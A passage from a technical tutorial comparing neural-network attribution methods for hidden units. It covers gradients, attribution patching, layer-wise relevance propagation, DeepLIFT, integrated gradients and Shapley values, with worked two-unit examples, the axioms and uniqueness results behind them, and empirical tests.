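| h1/4 + h2/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 |

In the top row either unit is enough, in the middle row the output needs both, and in the bottom row they work independently. Disabling the behaviour requires removing both units in the top network but only one in the middle network, and the Shapley values do not show this difference.

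Ghorbani and Zou's scores take interactions into account, which they count as a strength, but the scores combine these interactions into one number per unit. The last column shows the interaction separately, as the joint effect of switching on both units minus the sum of their separate effects. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions can't reveal redundancy, and propose analysing pairs. That is feasible for 256 experts, which form 32,640 pairs, but Inception-v3's channels form 148 million, and some interactions involve more than two units.

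Comparing removal with restoration takes far less computation and still distinguishes the three rows. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to sort the connections in language models into those that back one another up, those that work only together, and those whose effects simply add.

Another option is to look for the backups of particular units. Gong and colleagues remove a chosen set of units and measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining unit grows. In the two-unit example, removing h2 has no effect while h1 is present, but lowers y by 1 once h1 is gone. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single-head ablation. The method takes only about two runs per candidate and input, but the researcher must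 already know which units to remove first.

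## How gradients and relevance propagation differ

Gradients and relevance propagation need only the network's run on the actual input, so the user does not have to choose a reference. But most of these methods still compare the unit's activation with something, usually zero.

### Gradients and gradient times activation

The plain gradient doesn't account for how active a unit is. In Koenen and Wright's four-variable simulation, it gave the three variables with linear effects scores of about 1 in nearly every case, whether their values were high or low. Those scores correctly measure the network's sensitivity, but they don't show how much each variable contributed to a particular prediction.

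Gradient times activation (called gradient × input when the scores are for inputs) estimates how far the target would fall if a unit's activation went to zero and the gradient stayed constant. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this makes zero the implicit reference.

The forecast is exact if the later layers are linear, but it can be far off if they are nonlinear. Suppose a unit with activation h feeds into ReLU(h − 10). At h = 9.9, the output and the unit's score are both 0. At h = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the slope is now 1, so the unit scores 10.1 and the bias scores −10. DeepLIFT with a reference of zero gives the unit a score of 0.1.

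### Attribution patching

Attribution patching puts a chosen reference in place of the implicit zero. It multiplies the gradient by the unit's difference from reference:

score_j = (h_j − h′_j) × ∂G/∂h_j

Attribution patching approximates activation patching in one step. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all units, instead of a separate run for each unit.

The scores depend on where the software takes the gradient. In the two-unit example, the activations differ from their reference values by 2 and 1. At the actual input, both gradients are 0, so both scores are 0. At the reference, both gradients are 1, so the scores are 2 and 1. These add up to 3, although the output differs from its reference value by only 1.

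The two versions approximate different experiments. A gradient at the actual input estimates the effect of replacing a unit's actual activation with its reference activation. This estimate is right here, because replacing either unit's activation alone doesn't change y. A gradient at the reference estimates the effect of restoring a unit's actual activation. Restoring either unit raises y by 1, so the estimate is right for h2 but twice the true value for h1. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes the gradient at the original input, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes it at the reference.

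### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. Like DeepLIFT, it works backwards from the output, but it divides the score itself instead of a difference from reference. The share that reaches a unit is its relevance, R. If unit i has activation a_i and feeds neuron j with weight w_ij, its contribution to the neuron's sum is z_ij = a_i w_ij. The full sum is z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j, where b_j is the bias. The basic rule passes relevance back in proportion to the contributions:

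R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

If we replace each contribution in LRP with its difference from reference, we get DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. Taking differences cancels the bias, whereas LRP assigns it a share of the relevance, which can be large.

In the two-unit example, the bias absorbs all the relevance. The output is y = 1 − r, and at x = 2 the inner ReLU's output r is 0, so the entire score of 1 comes from the constant, and h1 and h2 both receive 0. The relevance still adds up to 1 if the bias is counted, so checking the total would not reveal a problem.

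The same thing happens in full-sized networks. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) applied the basic rule to the image classifier VGG-16 on 200 photographs. On average, the rule assigned 92% of the class score to the biases. The pixels had large positive and negative relevances that mostly cancelled.

Another weakness of the basic rule is that z_j can be close to zero, which makes the shares enormous. The stabilised ε-rule adds a small number to the size of the denominator:

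R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε × sign(z_j)) × R_j

Other rules favour positive contributions. The γ-rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before it computes the shares. The αβ-rule hands α times the relevance to the positive contributions and −β times to the negative ones, with α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0 it ignores negative contributions altogether and becomes the z⁺-rule. The table shows how a neuron with a relevance of 1 passes it on to two units that contribute 3 and −2.9 to its sum, with no bias:

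| Rule | To the unit contributing 3 | To the unit contributing −2.9 | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 | −29 | 1 |
| ε = 0.1 | 15 | −14.5 | 0.5 |
| γ = 1 | 1.94 | −0.94 | 1 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| z⁺ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ε-rule limits the size of the shares by discarding some of the relevance. On the two-unit example with ε = 0.1, the bias gets 0.91, the remaining 0.09 is lost, and both units still get 0. The γ-rule preserves the total, and *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) shows that every share shrinks in magnitude as γ rises. As γ approaches infinity, the γ-rule becomes the z⁺-rule, a known result that *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) restates.

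The choice among these rules matters about as much as the choice of reference does in other methods, and users often mix them. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tests a common combination, which uses the ε-rule in fully connected layers and the γ-rule in most convolutional ones. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) object that parameters such as ε and γ need tuning for each dataset. They propose a parameter-free rule that avoids dividing by small numbers but preserves the total relevance only up to a factor.

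### Excitation backpropagation

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) derives the z⁺-rule differently, from a random walk that starts at the chosen class and steps back one layer at a time. From neuron j, the walk moves to unit i with probability proportional to a_i w_ij if the weight is positive, and never moves along a negative weight. A unit's score is the probability that the walk passes through it.

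These scores are never negative, and maps for different classes can look alike. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. To correct for this, the contrastive form adds an artificial "not elephant" output, whose weights are those of "elephant" with the signs reversed. Zhang and colleagues subtract the "not elephant" map from the "elephant" map and keep only the positive part.

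Suppose three units in the last hidden layer have activations of 4, 2 and 3, and "elephant" weights of 1, 2 and −1. The positive contributions are 4 and 4, so a walk from "elephant" goes to each of the first two units with probability 1/2. A walk from "not elephant" always goes to the third. The contrastive scores are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. If an edge detector in an earlier layer supplies the same share of each unit's excitation, its score is zero because its support for "elephant" cancels its support for "not elephant". Since the calculation is linear, one backward pass can carry the contrastive scores down to any layer.

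This contrast compares two outputs on the same image. It uses no reference input, so it can't show what changed between one image and another. "Contrastive" has a different meaning in *DLBacktrace* (Sankarapu, Chitroda and colleagues, 2025), a relevance method from the company AryaXAI. Its "contrastive mode" gives each unit separate positive and negative scores. Its default mode resembles the basic rule and explicitly reports the biases' share.

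On the two-unit example, both forms of excitation backpropagation give 0 and 0. The output's only incoming connection has a negative weight and comes from an inactive neuron, so neither walk can leave the output. The plain form's result depends on how we write the network. The formula h1 + h2 − ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) computes the same y, but it gives both units direct positive connections to the output, so the plain form scores them 2/3 and 1/3. The contrastive form still gives 0 and 0, because the walk from "not y" reaches the two units in the same proportions as the walk from y.

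### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues show that several of these methods differ only in the slope they use at each nonlinear function f. The backward pass is otherwise the ordinary chain rule, and the last step multiplies the result by the activation or by its difference from reference. If z is the function's input and z⁰ its input on the reference, the slopes are:

| Method | Slope at the nonlinear function | Final multiplication |
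|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | f′(z) | activation |
| LRP, basic rule or very small ε | f(z) / z | activation |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | difference from reference |

For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the gradient, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. Basic LRP therefore equals gradient times activation in any network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs. LRP also equals DeepLIFT with a zero reference if the network has no biases and f(0) = 0, because every neuron's reference activation is then 0.

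When both conditions hold, all three methods give the same result as integrating the gradient along a straight line from zero. Without biases, scaling up all the activations together scales every later sum by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off and the gradient stays constant. The two-unit example does not meet the conditions because it has biases, which cause the saturation.

LRP can fail badly with other functions. The sigmoid of 0.01 is about 0.5025, so f(z)/z is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that in networks with sigmoids, the ε-rule concentrated relevance on a few inputs and failed to produce meaningful scores.

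### Relevance that ignores the later layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) identified a more serious problem. With the z⁺-rule, the relevance that reaches the early layers hardly depends on what the later layers compute.

For example, suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts in the left unit, the split between left and right is 0.6 to 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 to 0.48 after two, and 0.504 to 0.496 after three. If it all starts in the right unit, the numbers are reversed. Repeated averaging makes the two starting points nearly indistinguishable after three layers. Negative shares prevent this. If each unit instead passed on 1.6 and −0.6 times its relevance, the gap between the two cases would more than double at every layer.

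Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries always blends its inputs like this. They then started the backward pass with random relevances on 200 images. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the modified rules, including the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1, turned different random starts into almost the same pattern, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical. The exceptions were basic LRP and DeepLIFT, whose linear rule lets positive and negative relevance mix. When they removed that mixing from DeepLIFT, it failed too.

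As a result, explanations of different classes look the same to users. Gibaru and Nyiri confirmed this on 50 photographs. With the z⁺-rule, the pixel rankings for VGG-16's top two classes had a correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.76 for the basic rule. Contrastive excitation backpropagation helps because its subtraction introduces negative numbers at the top layer, but Sixt and colleagues argue that the blending resumes below it. Units close to the output should be less affected, because few layers lie between them and the score.

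Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include most of LRP's inventors, replied to this kind of criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They address tests that replace the later layers' weights with random numbers and check whether the explanation changes. They argue that noisy explanations do well on such tests whatever their merit. They add that channels with large activations tend to remain influential even under random weights, so a good explanation should change only partly. They also blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 images, and LRP predicted the effect on the output better than gradients or integrated gradients did.

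Both findings can be true. Most test photographs contain one main object, so a map that highlights the object does well in a blurring test even if it would look the same for every class. The reply also doesn't address the strongest evidence, which comes from comparing the maps for two classes and requires no random weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends the maps differently, arguing that they show which information in the input the network used and that people misread them by treating them as scores. On that reading, the z⁺-rule is a poor way to divide a class score among units.

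### Relevance methods of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused on transformers, where attention and layer normalisation break the rule that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The usual fix is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation's scale as constants during the backward pass. As a result, a unit gets no credit for directing attention to a particular word.

Relevance patching, the method in *RelP*, combines such rules with a reference. It uses the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with LRP's coefficient, R_j / h_j. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass. Jafari and colleagues compared them with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. For the fully connected blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by activation patching was 0.006 for attribution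 patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The advantage was much smaller for some other components.

This gain comes from avoiding the noise that gradients accumulate in deep transformers, not from solving saturation. In a network of ReLUs, the basic rule's coefficient equals the gradient, so relevance patching with that rule also gives 0 and 0 on the two-unit example.

Other work looks for a common theory. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives both gradients and the αβ-rule from a game in which two players choose routes from the output back to the input. It compares the routes instead of the finished maps, and so can distinguish a trained network from a partly randomised one even when their maps look similar. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) extends relevance consistently from single units to paths and subnetworks.

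Gibaru and Nyiri derive the main LRP rules from a single optimisation problem and fix a flaw in the αβ-rule. When a neuron has no negative contributions, the usual software passes on α times its relevance. In one of their examples, this turns a relevance of 12 into 24, while their version keeps it at 12. They also trace the relevance of an image region through the hidden units. In 200 photographs of cats and dogs, the head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body, and the relevance of the two regions passed largely through different channels.

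### Scores, costs and uses

The table lists each method's scores on the two-unit example at x = 2, with x = 0 as the reference for methods that need one. It also lists the compute needed to score n units, with k steps for the path methods and m random orders for the Shapley value.

| Method | h1 | h2 | Cost in passes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward | What would a tiny change in the unit do? |
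| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward | How far would the target fall if its slope stayed the same down to zero activation? |
| Attribution patching, gradient at the input | 0 | 0 | 2 forward, 1 backward | Roughly what would removing the unit do? |
| Attribution patching, gradient at the reference | 2 | 1 | 2 forward, 1 backward | Roughly what would restoring the unit do? |
| LRP, basic or ε-rule | 0 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward | How does the score divide among units and biases? |
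| Excitation backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward | Which units excite this output? |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward | Which units excite this output more than its opposite? |
| DeepLIFT | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 forward, 1 backward | How does the difference divide, step by step, in proportion to the changes? |
| Layer integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | about k forward, k backward | How does it divide if all activations move together? |
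| Conductance | 1 | 0 | about k forward, k backward | How does it divide as the input moves? |
| Internal influence | 1/2 | 1/2 | about k forward, k backward | How sensitive is the target on average along the path? |
| Removing one unit | 0 | 0 | n + 2 forward | What is lost without this unit alone? |
| Restoring one unit | 1 | 1 | n + 2 forward | What does this unit achieve alone? |
| Shapley value, sampled | 1/2 | 1/2 | m × (n + 1) forward | What does the unit add on average over all orders? |

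A gradient is the better choice for questions about small changes, such as which unit to nudge to alter the output, or how an attacker could change the answer with a barely visible alteration. Attribution patching suits a first search through many thousands of units, especially when the paired inputs differ little. Ablation can then check the highest-ranking units and a sample of the low-ranking ones, in case saturation has made some important units rank low. In a deep transformer, relevance patching seems safer for this first search.

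Relevance propagation is useful when no reference makes sense and the user wants to account for the whole score. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tests explanation methods on a simple chaotic system, recommends LRP for auditing which variables a model relies on, but describes it as less suited to diagnosing how unstable the system is. Adding up the share of relevance that went to the biases and repeating the calculation for a second class are worthwhile checks before relying on the scores. If the biases hold most of the relevance, or the units rank the same for both classes, DeepLIFT is an alternative that needs only one more forward pass.

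## Which axioms the methods satisfy

In the two-unit example, complete methods give h1 between half and all of the credit. One way to choose between them is to list axioms, the properties any reasonable division should have, and check which methods satisfy them. Sundararajan and colleagues borrowed this approach from the economics of cost sharing because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty network or an unnatural test input.

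### Six axioms

Let A_i(F) be the contribution of component i to the target F, for a given input x and reference x′. The components can be input values or units of a layer. If they are units, x and x′ are lists of activations and F stands for only the later layers.

Completeness gives the scores a scale:

Σ_i A_i(F) = F(x) − F(x′)

If a network sets insurance premiums in dollars and the attribution method satisfies completeness, a component's contribution of 40 means 40 dollars of the premium. Without completeness, it might mean only that the component ranks above one with a score of 30.

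Sensitivity applies when the input differs from the reference in a single component:

If x_j = x′_j for all j ≠ i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then A_i(F) ≠ 0

Gradients violate this axiom when the output saturates. But the axiom is weak, since removing units one at a time satisfies it and still assigns zero to both units in the two-unit example. The axiom allows this because both activations differ from the reference.

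The dummy axiom is about components that the output never depends on:

If changing component i never changes F, then A_i(F) = 0

Without the axiom that a unit gets no credit if the output doesn't depend on it, a method could divide the difference in output equally among all the units in a layer. That method would satisfy the other five axioms but give credit to units with no connection to the output. The converse of the axiom doesn't hold. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the example of cos(2πx1) + sin(2πx2), with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x1 = 1/4 the cosine is 0, which is also its average, so x1 has a Shapley value of 0 even though the function depends on it.

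Linearity lets us add and subtract explanations:

A_i(aF + bG) = a × A_i(F) + b × A_i(G)

Contrasts between two class scores, such as "car rather than truck", rely on this axiom. A method that replaced negative scores with zero would violate it.

Symmetry prevents arbitrary preferences:

If swapping components i and j never changes F, and x_i = x_j and x′_i = x′_j, then A_i(F) = A_j(F)

If two activations both rose from 0 to 1 and the output were min(1, h1 + h2), a method that always switched units on in numerical order would give the first unit all the attribution because of its number. In the two-unit example, the symmetry axiom rules out neither an equal split nor a split of 2/3 and 1/3, because the activations differ (2 and 1) and the axiom doesn't apply.

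Finally, implementation invariance requires the same scores for two networks that always give the same output:

If F(z) = G(z) for every input z, then A_i(F) = A_i(G) for every i

Training can produce networks that compute the same function with different weights, for instance because they started from different weights. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for attributions to differ between such networks.

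### DeepLIFT on two equivalent networks

Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy all six axioms, but DeepLIFT does not. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

When x1 is below 1, both output 0. When it is above 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLUs are equal. The two networks therefore agree on every input. With a reference of (0, 0) and an actual input of (3, 1), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. The Rescale rule then gives:

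| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the outer ReLU, reference and actual | −1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Multiplier of the outer ReLU | 1/2 | 1 |
| Change in that input due to x1 | 3 | 2 |
| Change in that input due to x2 | −1 | −1 |
| Contribution of x1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Contribution of x2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Both networks subtract a threshold of 1, but in different places. In f, the outer ReLU applies the threshold to the combined inputs, which halves the credit of both. In g, an inner ReLU applies it to x1 alone. Integrated gradients depend only on the slope of the whole function, so they assign 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2 in both networks.

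Because of this failure, DeepLIFT also breaks the dummy axiom, except when the component has no connection to the output. A network that computes f − g outputs 0 for every input, but the Rescale rule gives x1 a contribution of −0.5 and x2 a contribution of 0.5.

RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both f and g, but its scores differ for other pairs of networks that compute the same function. For example, a network can find the maximum of three numbers by comparing two of them and then comparing the larger with the third. If all three rise from 0 to 1, RevealCancel gives 1/2 to the third number and 1/4 to each of the others. Changing which number is compared last therefore changes the scores, even though the network still computes the same function.

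### The dispute over uniqueness

A convincing list of axioms would make the choice of method easy if only one method satisfied it. To support integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the reference to the input, are the only methods that satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths could satisfy the same axioms. The Shapley value is such an average, taken over the n! paths that switch on the n components one at a time.

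The first step relied on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this theorem does not apply to neural networks. In Friedman's setting, extra demand never lowers the cost, and nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall as an input rises, so that input's contribution can be negative.

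Friedman's theorem concerns monotone paths, on which no component ever turns back. Once negative contributions are possible, other paths satisfy the four axioms too. The counterexample uses F = x1 × x2, a reference of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 0), with a path that takes a detour:

1. From (0, 0) to (0, 1), the product stays at 0, so neither input gets credit.
2. From (0, 1) to (1, 1), x1 raises the product to 1 and gets a contribution of 1.
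3. From (1, 1) to (1, 0), x2 lowers the product to 0 and gets a contribution of −1.

When both inputs are between 0 and 1, raising either one never lowers their product, so neither a monotone path nor an average of monotone paths can produce a negative score here. Lundstrom and colleagues read the 2017 claim as covering only monotone paths and their averages, and on that reading it is false.

They repaired it with an additional axiom, non-decreasing positivity:

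If F never falls along any monotone path from x′ to x, then A_i(F) ≥ 0 for every i

A method satisfies this axiom together with completeness, dummy and linearity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. To prove this for smooth networks, Lundstrom and colleagues shift and reflect the coordinates so that the reference is zero and every component rises. They then add to F a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases. Friedman's theorem applies to this sum, and linearity allows them to subtract the added part again. The result extends to networks with ReLUs as long as the paths do not run along kinks. The new axiom also repairs two uniqueness claims from 2020 that had used cost-sharing theorems in the same way. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average of path methods of some kind.

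The second step had a gap too. Lerma and Lucas found in 2021 that a path method can preserve symmetry and still differ from integrated gradients. Its path runs straight whenever two components share their start and end values, and bends in all other cases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed the gap by requiring that the scores stay the same when a component's unit of measurement changes, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The path must then have the same shape for every input and reference, and among monotone paths only the straight line also preserves symmetry.

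They also prove that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain other sets of axioms, without assuming a path in advance. Each set contains an axiom that the Shapley value breaks:

- **Proportionality.** If the output depends only on the sum of the components and the reference is zero, the contributions must be proportional to the components. In the two-unit example, this requires 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 1/2 each.
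- **Symmetric monotonicity.** If one component's slope is never greater than another's, its contribution per unit of change must not be greater either. In the example, the slopes are always equal, so the contributions per unit of change must be equal too. The Shapley value gives h1 a contribution of 1/4 per unit of change and h2 one of 1/2.
- **Powers.** If the output is x1 to the power of 100 times x2, and both rise from zero, x1 must get 100/101 of the credit and x2 the rest. The Shapley value gives them half each.

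These axioms are less obvious than the original six. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for investors who share a profit than for the inputs of a network. They doubt that any single method is best, and suggest using the axioms to decide when integrated gradients suits the question.

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that its axioms determine the attribution formula once a smooth path is chosen. This leaves the question of which path to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that the agreement between several sets of axioms supports integrated gradients, but objects that each result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The claim about the path seems too strong, because the proportionality result covers methods that use no path. However, someone who prefers the Shapley value can reject proportionality.

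### Axioms for averaged references

Methods that average over many references need their own versions of some axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues state four of them for a random reference X′, where E_i is the average contribution of component i:

| Axiom | Version for averaged references |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The contributions add up to F(x) minus the average of F(X′). |
| Sensitivity | If the references differ from x only in component i, and the average of F(X′) is not F(x), then E_i ≠ 0. |
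| Symmetry | If swapping i and j never changes F, x_i = x_j, and swapping X′_i and X′_j leaves the distribution of references unchanged, then E_i = E_j. |
| Non-decreasing positivity | If F never falls on the way from any of the references to x, then E_i ≥ 0 for every i. |

Dummy, linearity and implementation invariance carry over directly. Averaged integrated gradients, which the second section introduced as expected gradients, satisfies all seven.

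With several references, the symmetry axiom applies to them as a group. Let the output be h1 × h2, with both activations at 1, and let the references (0, 1) and (1, 0) be equally likely. h1 gets all the credit relative to the first reference, and h2 gets it all relative to the second, but on average each unit gets 1/2. The sensitivity axiom allows a score of zero for a component that mattered in every comparison. This can happen when the output is 1 higher than on half of the references and 1 lower than on the other half, because the average difference is then zero.

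### What changes for hidden units

Two networks that compute the same function may have different hidden units, so implementation invariance can't determine what a unit should score. It can't do so even when the units are identical. In the two-unit example, we can replace the later layers, min(1, h1 + h2), with h1 − h2. For x between 0 and 1, h2 is 0 and both formulas give x. Above 1, h2 is always 1 less than h1 and both formulas give 1. The two networks have the same units with the same activations and the same output on every input, but the scores differ:

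| Later layers | DeepLIFT | Layer integrated gradients | Conductance | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, h1 + h2) | 2/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| h1 − h2 | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 |

The scores correctly differ, because h2 lowers the output in the second network but never in the first. The scores reflect what would happen if one unit changed without the other, and the two formulas can then give different outputs. When h1 is 0 and h2 is 1, which no input produces, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives −1.

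For hidden units, then, implementation invariance should apply only to later layers that agree on every combination of activations. The next table judges the methods by that standard, with the other axioms also applied to the later layers:

| Axiom | DeepLIFT, Rescale | Layer integrated gradients | Conductance | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sensitivity | yes | yes | not always | yes |
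| Dummy | only for unconnected units | yes | yes | yes |
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | not always | yes | not always | yes |
| Implementation invariance | no | yes | yes, with the same activations along the path | yes |

Conductance can break symmetry because the first layers determine which unit's activation changes first. If we double h2 in the two-unit example, both activations rise from 0 to 2 and the output formula is symmetric in them, but the conductances are still 1 and 0.

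Conductance can break sensitivity when an activation reverses direction along the path. Suppose the later layers compute min(h1, h2), where h1 is 0 on the reference and 1 on the actual input, and h2 is 1 on both. As the input moves from the reference to the actual input, h2 first drops to 0, then h1 rises to 1, and then h2 returns to 1. The output rises only during the last stretch, when h2 is the smaller of the two. Conductance therefore gives h2 all the credit and h1 none, although only h1 differs from its reference activation. Sundararajan and colleagues said that completeness implies sensitivity. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this holds for monotone paths but not for all paths.

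The repaired uniqueness theorem also doesn't cover conductance when the activations follow a path that doubles back. The activations could follow the detour in the counterexample above, and a unit would then get −1 even though raising its activation never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues take conductance as a sign that such paths are useful. In this example, the −1 is correct in that the output fell when the unit returned to zero.

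### What complete and linear methods cannot tell

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues prove that every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing at certain questions about a model. Here "linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each component, each component's score is the change in its own function relative to the reference. Any method that satisfies the completeness, dummy and linearity axioms has this property.

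The questions concern the model's behaviour close to the actual input:

- Does the output change by more than a certain amount when one component moves a little?
- Would raising the component give a higher output than lowering it? Someone whose loan application has failed might ask this.
- Does the component have any effect nearby, or can we ignore it?

A single unit is enough to show the problem. The three formulas below give the same output at the reference, h = 0, and at the actual activation, h = 2. Completeness therefore forces every method to give the unit a contribution of 1 in all three cases:

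| Output | Contribution of h | Slope at h = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, h) | 1 | 0 |
| h/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2h − 3 × ReLU(h − 1) | 1 | −1 |

The contribution alone is not enough to tell whether a small increase in h would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to contain such alternatives, and neural networks easily meet this condition. It describes the worst case, so scores may still be informative about particular networks. The theorem is about inputs, but the same argument applies to hidden units because the later layers are a function of the activations. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, for example with slightly higher and lower values of the component.

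Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a broader negative result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions that the model might be computing to a less complex set, where complexity is roughly the ability to fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are not informative for arbitrary differentiable functions, nor are Shapley values for arbitrary decision trees. Both become informative under stronger assumptions, such as that the function has small gradients and curvature, or that the tree is shallow. An explanation can also become informative if its provider guarantees that it holds throughout a region around the input. These results apply to someone who sees only a prediction and its explanation, such as an auditor, whereas a researcher who has the network can run further tests.

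*InstaSHAP* argues that questions about slopes are the wrong test for Shapley values, which measure how far a component has moved the output. It also proposes recomputing the scores while one component moves through a range of values, which would distinguish the three formulas in the table. This works, but by completeness the scores at each point add up to the output's difference from its reference value, so running the network at the same points would distinguish the formulas with less computation.

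One component's recomputed scores can also mislead when components interact. In the two-unit example with h2 at 1, lowering h1 from 1 to 0.5 reduces its Shapley value from 0.5 to 0.25, but the output stays at 1 because h2's share rises to 0.75. *InstaSHAP* regards interactions as the true limitation of Shapley values, and notes that the impossibility theorems do not capture it because they consider changes to only one component at a time. In its data on bicycle hire, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. A model that added up each variable's separate effect had an error of 17.4%, and allowing interactions between up to three variables cut this to 6.2%.

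## Testing whether the scores are right

Methods that satisfy the same axioms can still give a unit different scores, so researchers also test the scores by experiment. Most published tests check the scores of inputs, such as pixels, because researchers can more easily control which inputs matter. A good result on pixels is only indirect evidence about hidden units, which have their own reference activations and fewer layers after them.

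### Checking the total

The quickest test is the completeness check, which can reveal an unsupported layer, too few integration steps or a programming error. But wrong scores can still have the right sum. In the two-unit example, incorrect contributions of 5 and −4 would pass.

### Replacing a group of units

A stronger test uses the scores to make a prediction:

1. Choose a group of units and add up their contributions. The sum is the predicted fall in the target when the whole group returns to its reference activations.
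2. Set the group to those activations, rerun the later layers and record the actual fall.
3. Repeat this for many groups or inputs, and compare predictions with results.

If the group is a whole layer, every complete method predicts the fall correctly, so only smaller groups can separate such methods. The two-unit example has two of them:

| Group set to reference | Actual fall in y | DeepLIFT | Conductance | Shapley value | Removing one unit |
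|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

All four methods have the same mean absolute error, including the one that gives both units zero. The Shapley value has the lowest mean squared error, because squaring penalises large errors more heavily. No pair of scores could predict all three results, since both scores would have to be 0 and still add up to 1. Part of the error therefore comes from the interaction between the units, and no method that gives each unit a single score can remove it.

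### The digit-classifier experiment

In their 2018 paper on hidden neurons, Shrikumar and colleagues ran this test on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They used a black image as the reference, and the target was the highest class score minus the mean score over all classes. In each of the two convolutional layers, they picked the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their reference values and set them to those values. The error was the absolute difference between the actual change in the target and the sum of those neurons' contributions.

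| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| Gradient times difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |

In the second layer, the default settings cut the error by 43%. They differ from the Rescale version only in using RevealCancel in the fully connected layers, so RevealCancel must account for the gain. In the first layer, it cut the error by only 7%. A statistical test indicates that both reductions are unlikely to be due to chance, but the one in the first layer is too small to matter much in practice.

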